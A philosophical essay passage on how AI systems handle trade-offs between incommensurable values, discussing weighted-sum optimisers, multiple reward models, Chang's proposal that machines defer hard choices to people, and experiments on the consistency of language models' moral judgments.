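People within a country also disagree. Shimamoto and colleagues found similar median views on health inequality in the United States, Britain and Japan, although they had expected Americans to care less about it. Americans were more divided, with more people at both extremes. The main disagreement may therefore be among people in the same country, and a "national" settlement may only be the one that the winning side preferred. Boot's argument explains why other countries shouldn't call that settlement irrational, but it doesn't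 give the losing side at home a reason to stop objecting. The government should therefore leave them a real chance to reopen the question.

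## How AI systems settle conflicts of value

Officials and companies now leave some of these decisions to software. Its designers have to make it do something when fairness and total benefit conflict, even if they never ask whether the two have a common measure.

### Three methods in use

A self-driving car must repeatedly choose a path as it moves. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2026), the philosopher Kangyu Wang describes the usual method. The software scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. The weights help determine how much danger a cyclist faces to save a passenger ten seconds, though nobody claims that they express a defensible view of that trade-off.

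People keep more control over how donated livers are allocated. Allowing livers to be sent anywhere in the country gives the sickest patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but long journeys are costly and can damage the organ. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical American data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies. They recorded deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They then ruled out the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers adopt a policy, the software automatically ranks the candidates for each liver.

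The table gives invented figures for two undominated policies. Using a weighted sum means deciding how many deaths count as much as one point of regional inequality, then choosing the policy with the lower total.

| Policy | Deaths | Regional inequality | Total if a point counts as 3 deaths | Total if a point counts as 4 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local sharing | 1,000 | 10 | 1,030 | 1,040 |
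| National sharing | 1,020 | 4 | 1,032 | 1,036 |

Local sharing wins at the lower weight and national sharing at the higher one. Software that only lists undominated policies would show both.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire most of their priorities in training. Developers collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. They may also train it to follow written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Wang points out that developers still settle trade-offs between values with a weighted sum, because training needs a single score for each answer.

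In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri (2026) objects that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. Developers could rank the two principles, but under a strict ranking the smallest risk of harm would override any amount of help. If they tell the model to weigh the principles instead, the weight it gives each one comes from whatever it learned in training.

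### Why one score can't represent a hard choice

Wang calls a choice hard when the options are incommensurable, and argues that AI systems designed as optimisers can't identify such choices. A system that gives every option a number must treat one option as better or both as equal, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In the liver example, if a point of inequality counts as three deaths, local sharing leads by the equivalent of two deaths. If national sharing prevented two more deaths, the options would tie, and if it prevented three more, it would lead. The system's ranking always changes at an exact point, but under the small improvement test, incommensurable options have no such point.

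Listing the undominated options doesn't show which choices are hard. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, since only one includes cake, but the choice isn't hard. The list also doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. One shopper might be indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, while another shopper can't rank them. Both bundles are undominated for both shoppers, so the list is the same in both cases.

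Engineers can also measure how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options. But an even split might mean that the system lacks information, that the options are equally good or that they are incommensurable.

Wang's argument is convincing for systems with a single score, but it doesn't cover every kind of optimiser. Designers could give a system several sets of weights and have it report when the sets give different results, as Wang goes on to propose.

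Wang treats language models separately. An advanced model can probably explain well why the dilemma of Sartre's student is hard. Wang thinks the model is only playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text, since it has no mother to leave or country to fight for. This fairly describes a model that gives advice, but it matters less once a model acts on its own. A system that rejects a loan application has settled the conflict for the applicant, whatever process led to the rejection.

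### Three problems for alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Wang thinks failing to identify hard choices causes three problems for alignment.

Wang calls one of these problems blockage. Suppose every expert on liver allocation is completely certain that no single weight for regional inequality is correct. The designer of an optimiser still has to enter one, so the system can't represent what the experts believe. More research or a better vote wouldn't help, because the experts are neither uncertain nor divided. He accepts that a few moral theories, such as pure utilitarianism, avoid the problem because they rank everything.

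Another is untrustworthiness. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would think there was something wrong with him, and Wang suspects we would feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. This is the weakest of the three. The student's ease would alarm us because it would suggest he didn't care about his mother. We don't normally judge software by its hesitation, and a developer could easily make a system hesitate for show.

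A more practical problem is that choices are unreliable evidence of preferences. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after thinking through a hard choice. Her booking looks the same in each case. If a thousand travellers can't rank the two cities and 600 pick Lisbon because the website lists it first, a system trained on their bookings will learn that Lisbon is better. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) argues more broadly that plural, incompatible and incommensurable values make it hard for AI to model ethics comprehensively.

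Wang considers asking people to label choices as incommensurable, but doubts that many could distinguish this from indifference or uncertainty. He thinks relying on a few experts instead would be undemocratic. He may be too pessimistic about ordinary people, since Messerli and Reuter gave them the small improvement test online without teaching them any philosophy. Developers could similarly ask for three simple comparisons instead of one, though this would cost more and the answers could still reflect ignorance.

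Wang thinks the failure to identify hard choices matters more in AI systems than in older software, because AI systems are often more general and work with less supervision. That seems right, since a tax program applies rates that a legislature chose, whereas a general assistant will meet conflicts that nobody has considered. One could object that computers have made decisions this way for decades and few people complained. Wang accepts that older software had the same limit and says it would be a double standard to blame only AI for it.

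### Several reward models that must agree

Wang suggests giving a system several reward models that score the options with slightly different weights. He bases this on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that options are incommensurable when we can rationally order them in more than one way. If every reward model scores the same option highest, the system prefers that option. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent, and if they disagree, it reports a hard choice.

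A system for allocating livers might have one reward model that counts a point of inequality as three deaths and another that counts it as four. The two models rank the policies in the table differently. If national sharing caused 1,019 deaths instead of 1,020, their rankings would still differ. If it caused only 1,005, both would rank it higher. The system therefore meets the small improvement test while still responding to large improvements.

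But someone has to choose the range of weights. If the designers had used weights of two and three, both reward models would have favoured local sharing, and a hard choice would have looked easy. If they allow every weight from zero upwards, nearly every choice will look hard.

Disagreement between reward models might also reflect uncertainty about a single correct weight. Wang contrasts his proposal with robust optimisation, which he says assumes that such a weight exists. Yet the two differ mostly in how their designers interpret the weights. Forrester, who thinks that hard comparisons result from ignorance, could use the same software and interpret its reports differently. A report of disagreement would still be useful, but readers couldn't tell from it whether more research could settle the matter.

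The proposal also has the same weakness as weighted sums, which can never rank the mixed memorial design C first. Each reward model would choose A or B, and the system would report a conflict between those two without suggesting C. Wang doesn't claim to have tested whether his idea is feasible, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one reward model.

### Picking without resolving

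Even a system that identified hard choices would face what Wang calls the resolution problem. Wang defines resolving a choice as forming a preference through deliberation after starting with none, as Sartre's student would if he thought about what mattered to him and came to want to fight. Picking means taking an option without forming a preference, for instance by tossing a coin. Machines can easily pick, but Wang argues that they can't resolve, because no known technology lets them revise their own objectives as people do. Some systems can modify their reward models, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes.

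Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) reach a similar conclusion about robots. Chang thinks people can create reasons by committing themselves, and Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that fully autonomous robots can't do this.

The difference between people and machines may be smaller than this suggests. Unless the student discovers a reason he had missed, his new preference seems as arbitrary as the commitments Chang describes. A machine could also discover a missed reason or change its weights arbitrarily. Wang could reply that the student's new priorities are his own, while the machine's depend on rules that serve its designers. That difference in autonomy doesn't show that the student's choice is less arbitrary.

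Wang doubts that we should want machines to resolve hard choices. A system that can revise its aims might adopt harmful ones, and its decisions would be harder to explain. We may also want to reserve some trade-offs for people. But he suggests that choosing at random partly releases an agent from accountability. If we ever hold machines accountable for hard choices, which he admits is "a big 'if'", they would need to resolve those choices rather than pick at random.

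In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that it is sometimes good if nobody is responsible for what a machine does. A nurse who has to decide which of two patients gets the last bed might be glad to leave the decision to a machine. But the hospital would still be answerable for using the machine and for the rule it follows.

### Weight, pick or defer

Spizzirri argues that a system can keep a list of undominated options indefinitely, but it must take one of them when it acts. It can weight the values, which brings back the common measure that Berlin denied. It can pick arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks gives up the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can defer to people, which he says isn't practical for every decision and only adds facts about what people choose, not what they ought to choose.

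His example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. He concludes that there are no correct weights to find, but this doesn't show that the system's options can't be ranked. Even if free expression and safety have no common measure, the options for many posts are easy to rank. Removing a credible death threat is better than leaving it up, although removal takes away some of the writer's freedom.

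The trilemma is more serious for posts that really can't be ranked, but picking is then less damaging than Spizzirri supposes. If reason permits a moderator either to keep a post or to remove it, a system that picks one does only what a reasonable moderator could have done. It would be misaligned if it chose an option that all the permissible weightings ranked lower, or if it claimed that its pick was the only right one. Likewise, a company can adopt one permissible weight for consistency without believing that it measures what free expression is worth. Levi similarly held that we can act before resolving a conflict.

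An AI system must narrow the list of undominated options before it picks one at random. Not all of them are eligible, as the choice between the Holocaust and the cake shows, and a system that picked from the full list could do something terrible. Someone has to decide which weights on the values are permissible, so random picking reduces the need for human judgment but doesn't remove it.

Deferring to people is also better than Spizzirri allows. When a system asks an editor whether to publish a graphic photograph, it gets a decision from someone with the authority to make it, not just data about editors. That decision can settle what the system should do even if it proves nothing about what the photograph is worth. The more serious objection is the number of cases. If a platform reviewed ten million posts a day and one in a hundred was hard, people would have to decide 100,000 of them. At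 two minutes each, that would take more than 400 people working eight hours a day.

### Bringing people in

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will go on making choices for us and proposes designing them to recognise when options are on a par. Wang quotes her as saying that a machine facing such a choice "should halt its processing and await human input". She called this the parity model in a 2024 talk, according to the student newspaper The Dartmouth (*Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values*, 2024). Besides finding one option better, worse or equally good, the machine could find that the options are on a par and leave the decision to a person. A British government-funded grant for AI safety research now supports her work on the model (Oxford Faculty of Law, *The Parity Model*).

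Chang's main reason is that a machine can't make a commitment on a person's behalf. When an interviewer for the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell asked her why it matters if machines go wrong only in hard cases (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compared machines to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and marry a particular person. These may be perfectly good choices, but a child who always followed such advice would live the life her parents wanted.

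The comparison works well for careers and marriages. It is less convincing for a choice between local and national sharing of livers, because no single person's life is at stake in the same way and the official who decides shouldn't be expressing her own ideals.

Chang holds that a machine may toss a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but never because they are on a par. A machine would therefore have to tell parity from vagueness, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) adopt Chang's theory but treat the problem as one of vagueness. It might be more practical to let the stakes determine when a machine may toss a coin. For example, tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a traveller doesn't wrong the traveller, whichever of these theories is true.

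In an appendix, Wang further objects that Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means, and that Bryce Goodman, whose work on AI Chang cites, discusses only two kinds of machine learning. Neither deals with language models, which can explain why a choice is hard, though Goodman wrote before ChatGPT existed. Wang also thinks Chang doesn't show why machines must recognise hard choices, given that older software never did.

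Wang's most philosophical objection is that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons people have, and machines don't respond to reasons. A car that always arrives later instead of risking a pedestrian's life behaves as a good driver would, but Wang denies that it does so for a reason. Chang could reply that a machine could alert people to hard choices without having reasons of its own, just as a smoke alarm warns people of fire without understanding it. Wang also says that Chang and Goodman offer no constructive proposal, which seems unfair to Chang, since she proposes that the machine halt and ask a person.

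The best objection to her proposal is that some decisions can't wait. A car that asked its passenger to compare risks mid-turn would be more dangerous than one that chose on its own, and Wang makes the same point about algorithmic trading and some medical and military uses. But people can be consulted beforehand about a general rule instead of about each case. Regulators could decide years in advance how much room a car must leave for cyclists, much as policymakers choose a rule for allocating livers before any particular liver is available.

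Allan McCay, who has written about this problem since 2018, suggests in his 2025 article *Apples and oranges* that developers should build models that recognise choices between very different values and have some way of dealing with them. He thinks the difficulty of such choices may slow the automation of legal work, and that a system that can't resolve them rationally would be only "super-ish", not superintelligent. That standard may be too demanding, because if reason doesn't favour either option, even a perfect reasoner couldn't discover which is better.

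McCay also proposes a sort of Turing test of incommensurability. A machine passes Turing's original test if it can be mistaken for a person in conversation. A model could do well on a test of this kind by sounding torn, so it would be better to check whether its answers change in the right way when the options change.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers can ask language models to choose between outcomes and see whether the answers form a pattern, whether or not the models really make choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes similarly when the researchers asked in seven languages or changed the punctuation and spelling. This suggests that the model's priorities are fairly stable overall, but two long rankings can correlate highly even if many closely ranked options switch order.

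Later studies tested individual dilemmas. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts, one of which asks whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used ten pairs of differently worded dilemmas. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) presented dilemmas in groups of five variants and collected 366,120 forced choices. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgments and varied details such as point of view. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) compared answers to 18 value dilemmas in Korean and English.

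| What changed | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of 262 prompts | 4 | No statistically reliable shift |
| Wording of 10 dilemmas | 5 families | Same verdict on 9 or 10 |
| Variant of the dilemma, five in each group | 8 | All five answers matched in 57.4% to 69.2% of groups, depending on the model |
| Point of view | 4 | 37.9% of dilemmas withstood superficial changes but flipped with the point of view |
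| Language of 18 dilemmas | 8 | Two to six choices flipped for each model |

Simple paraphrases therefore seem to matter little, although ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Changes to the story or the language matter more. Van Nuenen found most of the instability in morally ambiguous cases, where the models were also less consistent when asked the same question again. We would expect this if the models had no firm ranking in those cases, but also if they were unsure what had happened.

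The study with five variants also reports that at least three of the five answers agreed in every group, and treats this as evidence of stable majority preferences. But when there are only two possible answers, at least three of five must agree, even if they are random. The share of groups with five matching answers is better evidence. It shows that the models' answers are far from random, because a fair coin would produce five matching answers only about 6 per cent of the time.

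Stability in a model's choices isn't always desirable. A hospital and an insurer might reasonably want different priorities from the same model, so a model that never changed its answer would serve at least one of them poorly. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) tests whether a change in an organisation's circumstances can reverse a model's usual choice, sampling 50 answers for each combination of scenario and condition.

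Models may differ from one another less than their overall rankings suggest. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models on four tasks. Some models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A mixture of several orderings often explained such inconsistencies better than a single ordering with random errors. In one task, based on the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, models with different overall rankings could share some of the underlying orderings. For example, two models might both sometimes put the number of lives first and sometimes the victims' age, but in different proportions.

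This only partly resembles the permissible orderings that Hájek and Rabinowicz describe. The experiment shows which orderings fit a model's answers, but not whether those orderings are rationally permissible. A model could easily mix a sensible ordering with a prejudiced one.

How researchers ask models about values also affects the results. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their answers to concrete conflicts. The models tended to give practical and personal values more priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, and abstract social values less. A developer who checks a model's values only with a questionnaire may therefore misjudge how it will choose when they conflict.

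AI systems also choose differently when offered a compromise. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared choices between two options with choices among four, which included a compromise and a reframed alternative. With four options, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose wisdom 8.4 percentage points more often, and they chose freedom 7.1 and 7.5 points less often, respectively. So a model that seems to favour freedom when given only two options may be choosing it partly because it lacks a better one.

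### The missing small improvement test

Some studies report that language models have nearly complete preferences, but consistent choices don't show that a model can rank its options. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures completeness by asking a model to choose between two options, then swapping their order and checking whether it makes the same choice. Its instructions include the sentence "You must choose one option." A person who can't rank law and music could pass this test by always choosing law.

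*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most models. But many models tended to choose the option listed first, and even models with high completeness didn't always treat two identical portfolios alike. If a model always takes the first option, averaging its answers over both orders gives an even split, which could look like indifference.

The small improvement test could help show whether a model is indifferent between two options, A and B. If it is, it should choose A+, a slightly better version of A, over B whichever is listed first. If its choice between A+ and B still depends on their order, even though it reliably chooses A+ over A, it isn't treating A and B as equally good. It might be unable to rank them, or the order might just be biasing its answers, so researchers would also need to let it answer that neither option is better.

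None of these experiments seems to do all of this. *Incoherent Values?*, a preprint from the MINT Lab, comes closest. It tests models with options A, A+ and B, looks for cycles in which a model prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, and concludes that models are not yet fully coherent. Such a cycle is incoherent if each answer expresses a preference. But if the model had to choose and couldn't rank B against either of the others, two of those answers might be arbitrary picks, and a person forced to choose could produce the same cycle.

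A better experiment would offer four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or neither is better but they aren't equal. Researchers would vary the wording and the order, then improve one option step by step until the model preferred it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that models could handle these questions, since they did no worse on several matching problems when people's preference lists were incomplete.

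Wang would object that behaviour alone can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. He is right that a model might merely repeat what people usually write about hard choices. But the test also relies only on answers when people take it, so his objection is a reason to interpret the results carefully, not to skip the experiment.

### Which values a system should serve

If a choice mainly affects the user, the system could let her set the priorities. A travel assistant can ask whether she cares more about architecture or cost, remove the options that are worse by her standards, and show her the rest. If she can't rank the remaining options, she can commit to one or tell the assistant to toss a coin.

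Letting each user weight the values doesn't work for allocating livers, because a surgeon could choose weights that favour her own patients. Public authorities could set the weights through the procedures they use for other decisions about patients, publish them and allow appeals. A company that sells the software has no similar authority, even if it chooses the weights carefully.

AI systems could also follow norms for the role they play. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the practice of aligning AI with people's preferences and, as Wang explains, want to align it with such norms instead. A system that assists a judge, for example, would follow different norms from one that assists a novelist. Wang replies that these norms can also conflict. The judge's assistant should be both fast and thorough, but its role doesn't determine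 exactly how much extra thoroughness would justify a day's delay. Role norms can still narrow the range of permissible weights, which would make hard choices less common.

Whoever sets the priorities should also be able to change them. Spizzirri thinks the real danger begins when developers rule out revising a specification while the system changes the world around it. For instance, an assistant that must obtain users' consent might become so trusted that people agree to things they would otherwise refuse. The people who wrote the consent rule may not have foreseen this.

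### One choice, copied many times

When a human official picks arbitrarily between two eligible options, her choice applies only in her own office. Suppose a thousand hospitals must decide whether younger or sicker patients should get a scarce drug first, and no reason settles the question. If they decide separately, perhaps 520 will favour the young and 480 the sick. If they all use the same AI system with the same weights, all thousand will favour the same group. Each hospital's choice is as reasonable as before, but a patient in the other group who is refused the drug at one hospital can no longer hope to do better at another.

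If the hospitals all use copies of one system, they will treat like patients alike, critics will have one rule to examine, and the developer can correct a mistake everywhere at once. These are good reasons to use one system when a choice has a right answer. But when the opposite choice would have been just as reasonable, using one system means that the same people keep losing. Chang raises a similar worry in an interview in Cherwell, saying that forcing a ranking distorts our values and that acting on it at scale amounts to misalignment.

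The system could draw lots for each patient, which would give both groups a chance, but two identical patients in neighbouring beds might then get different treatment. Alternatively, each hospital could choose its own weights within a range that a public authority has approved. This would preserve some variety and let doctors compare the results, but treatment would depend on where a patient lived, which many people already find unfair.

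A language model could tend to favour the same group in every hospital and still change its answer when a doctor described the case differently, which would combine the disadvantages of copying and of chance. Van Nuenen warns that outcomes may come to depend on how skilfully people present their cases. A hospital should therefore test such a model on many descriptions of the same patient before using it, to find out which group usually loses and whether changing the wording changes who loses.
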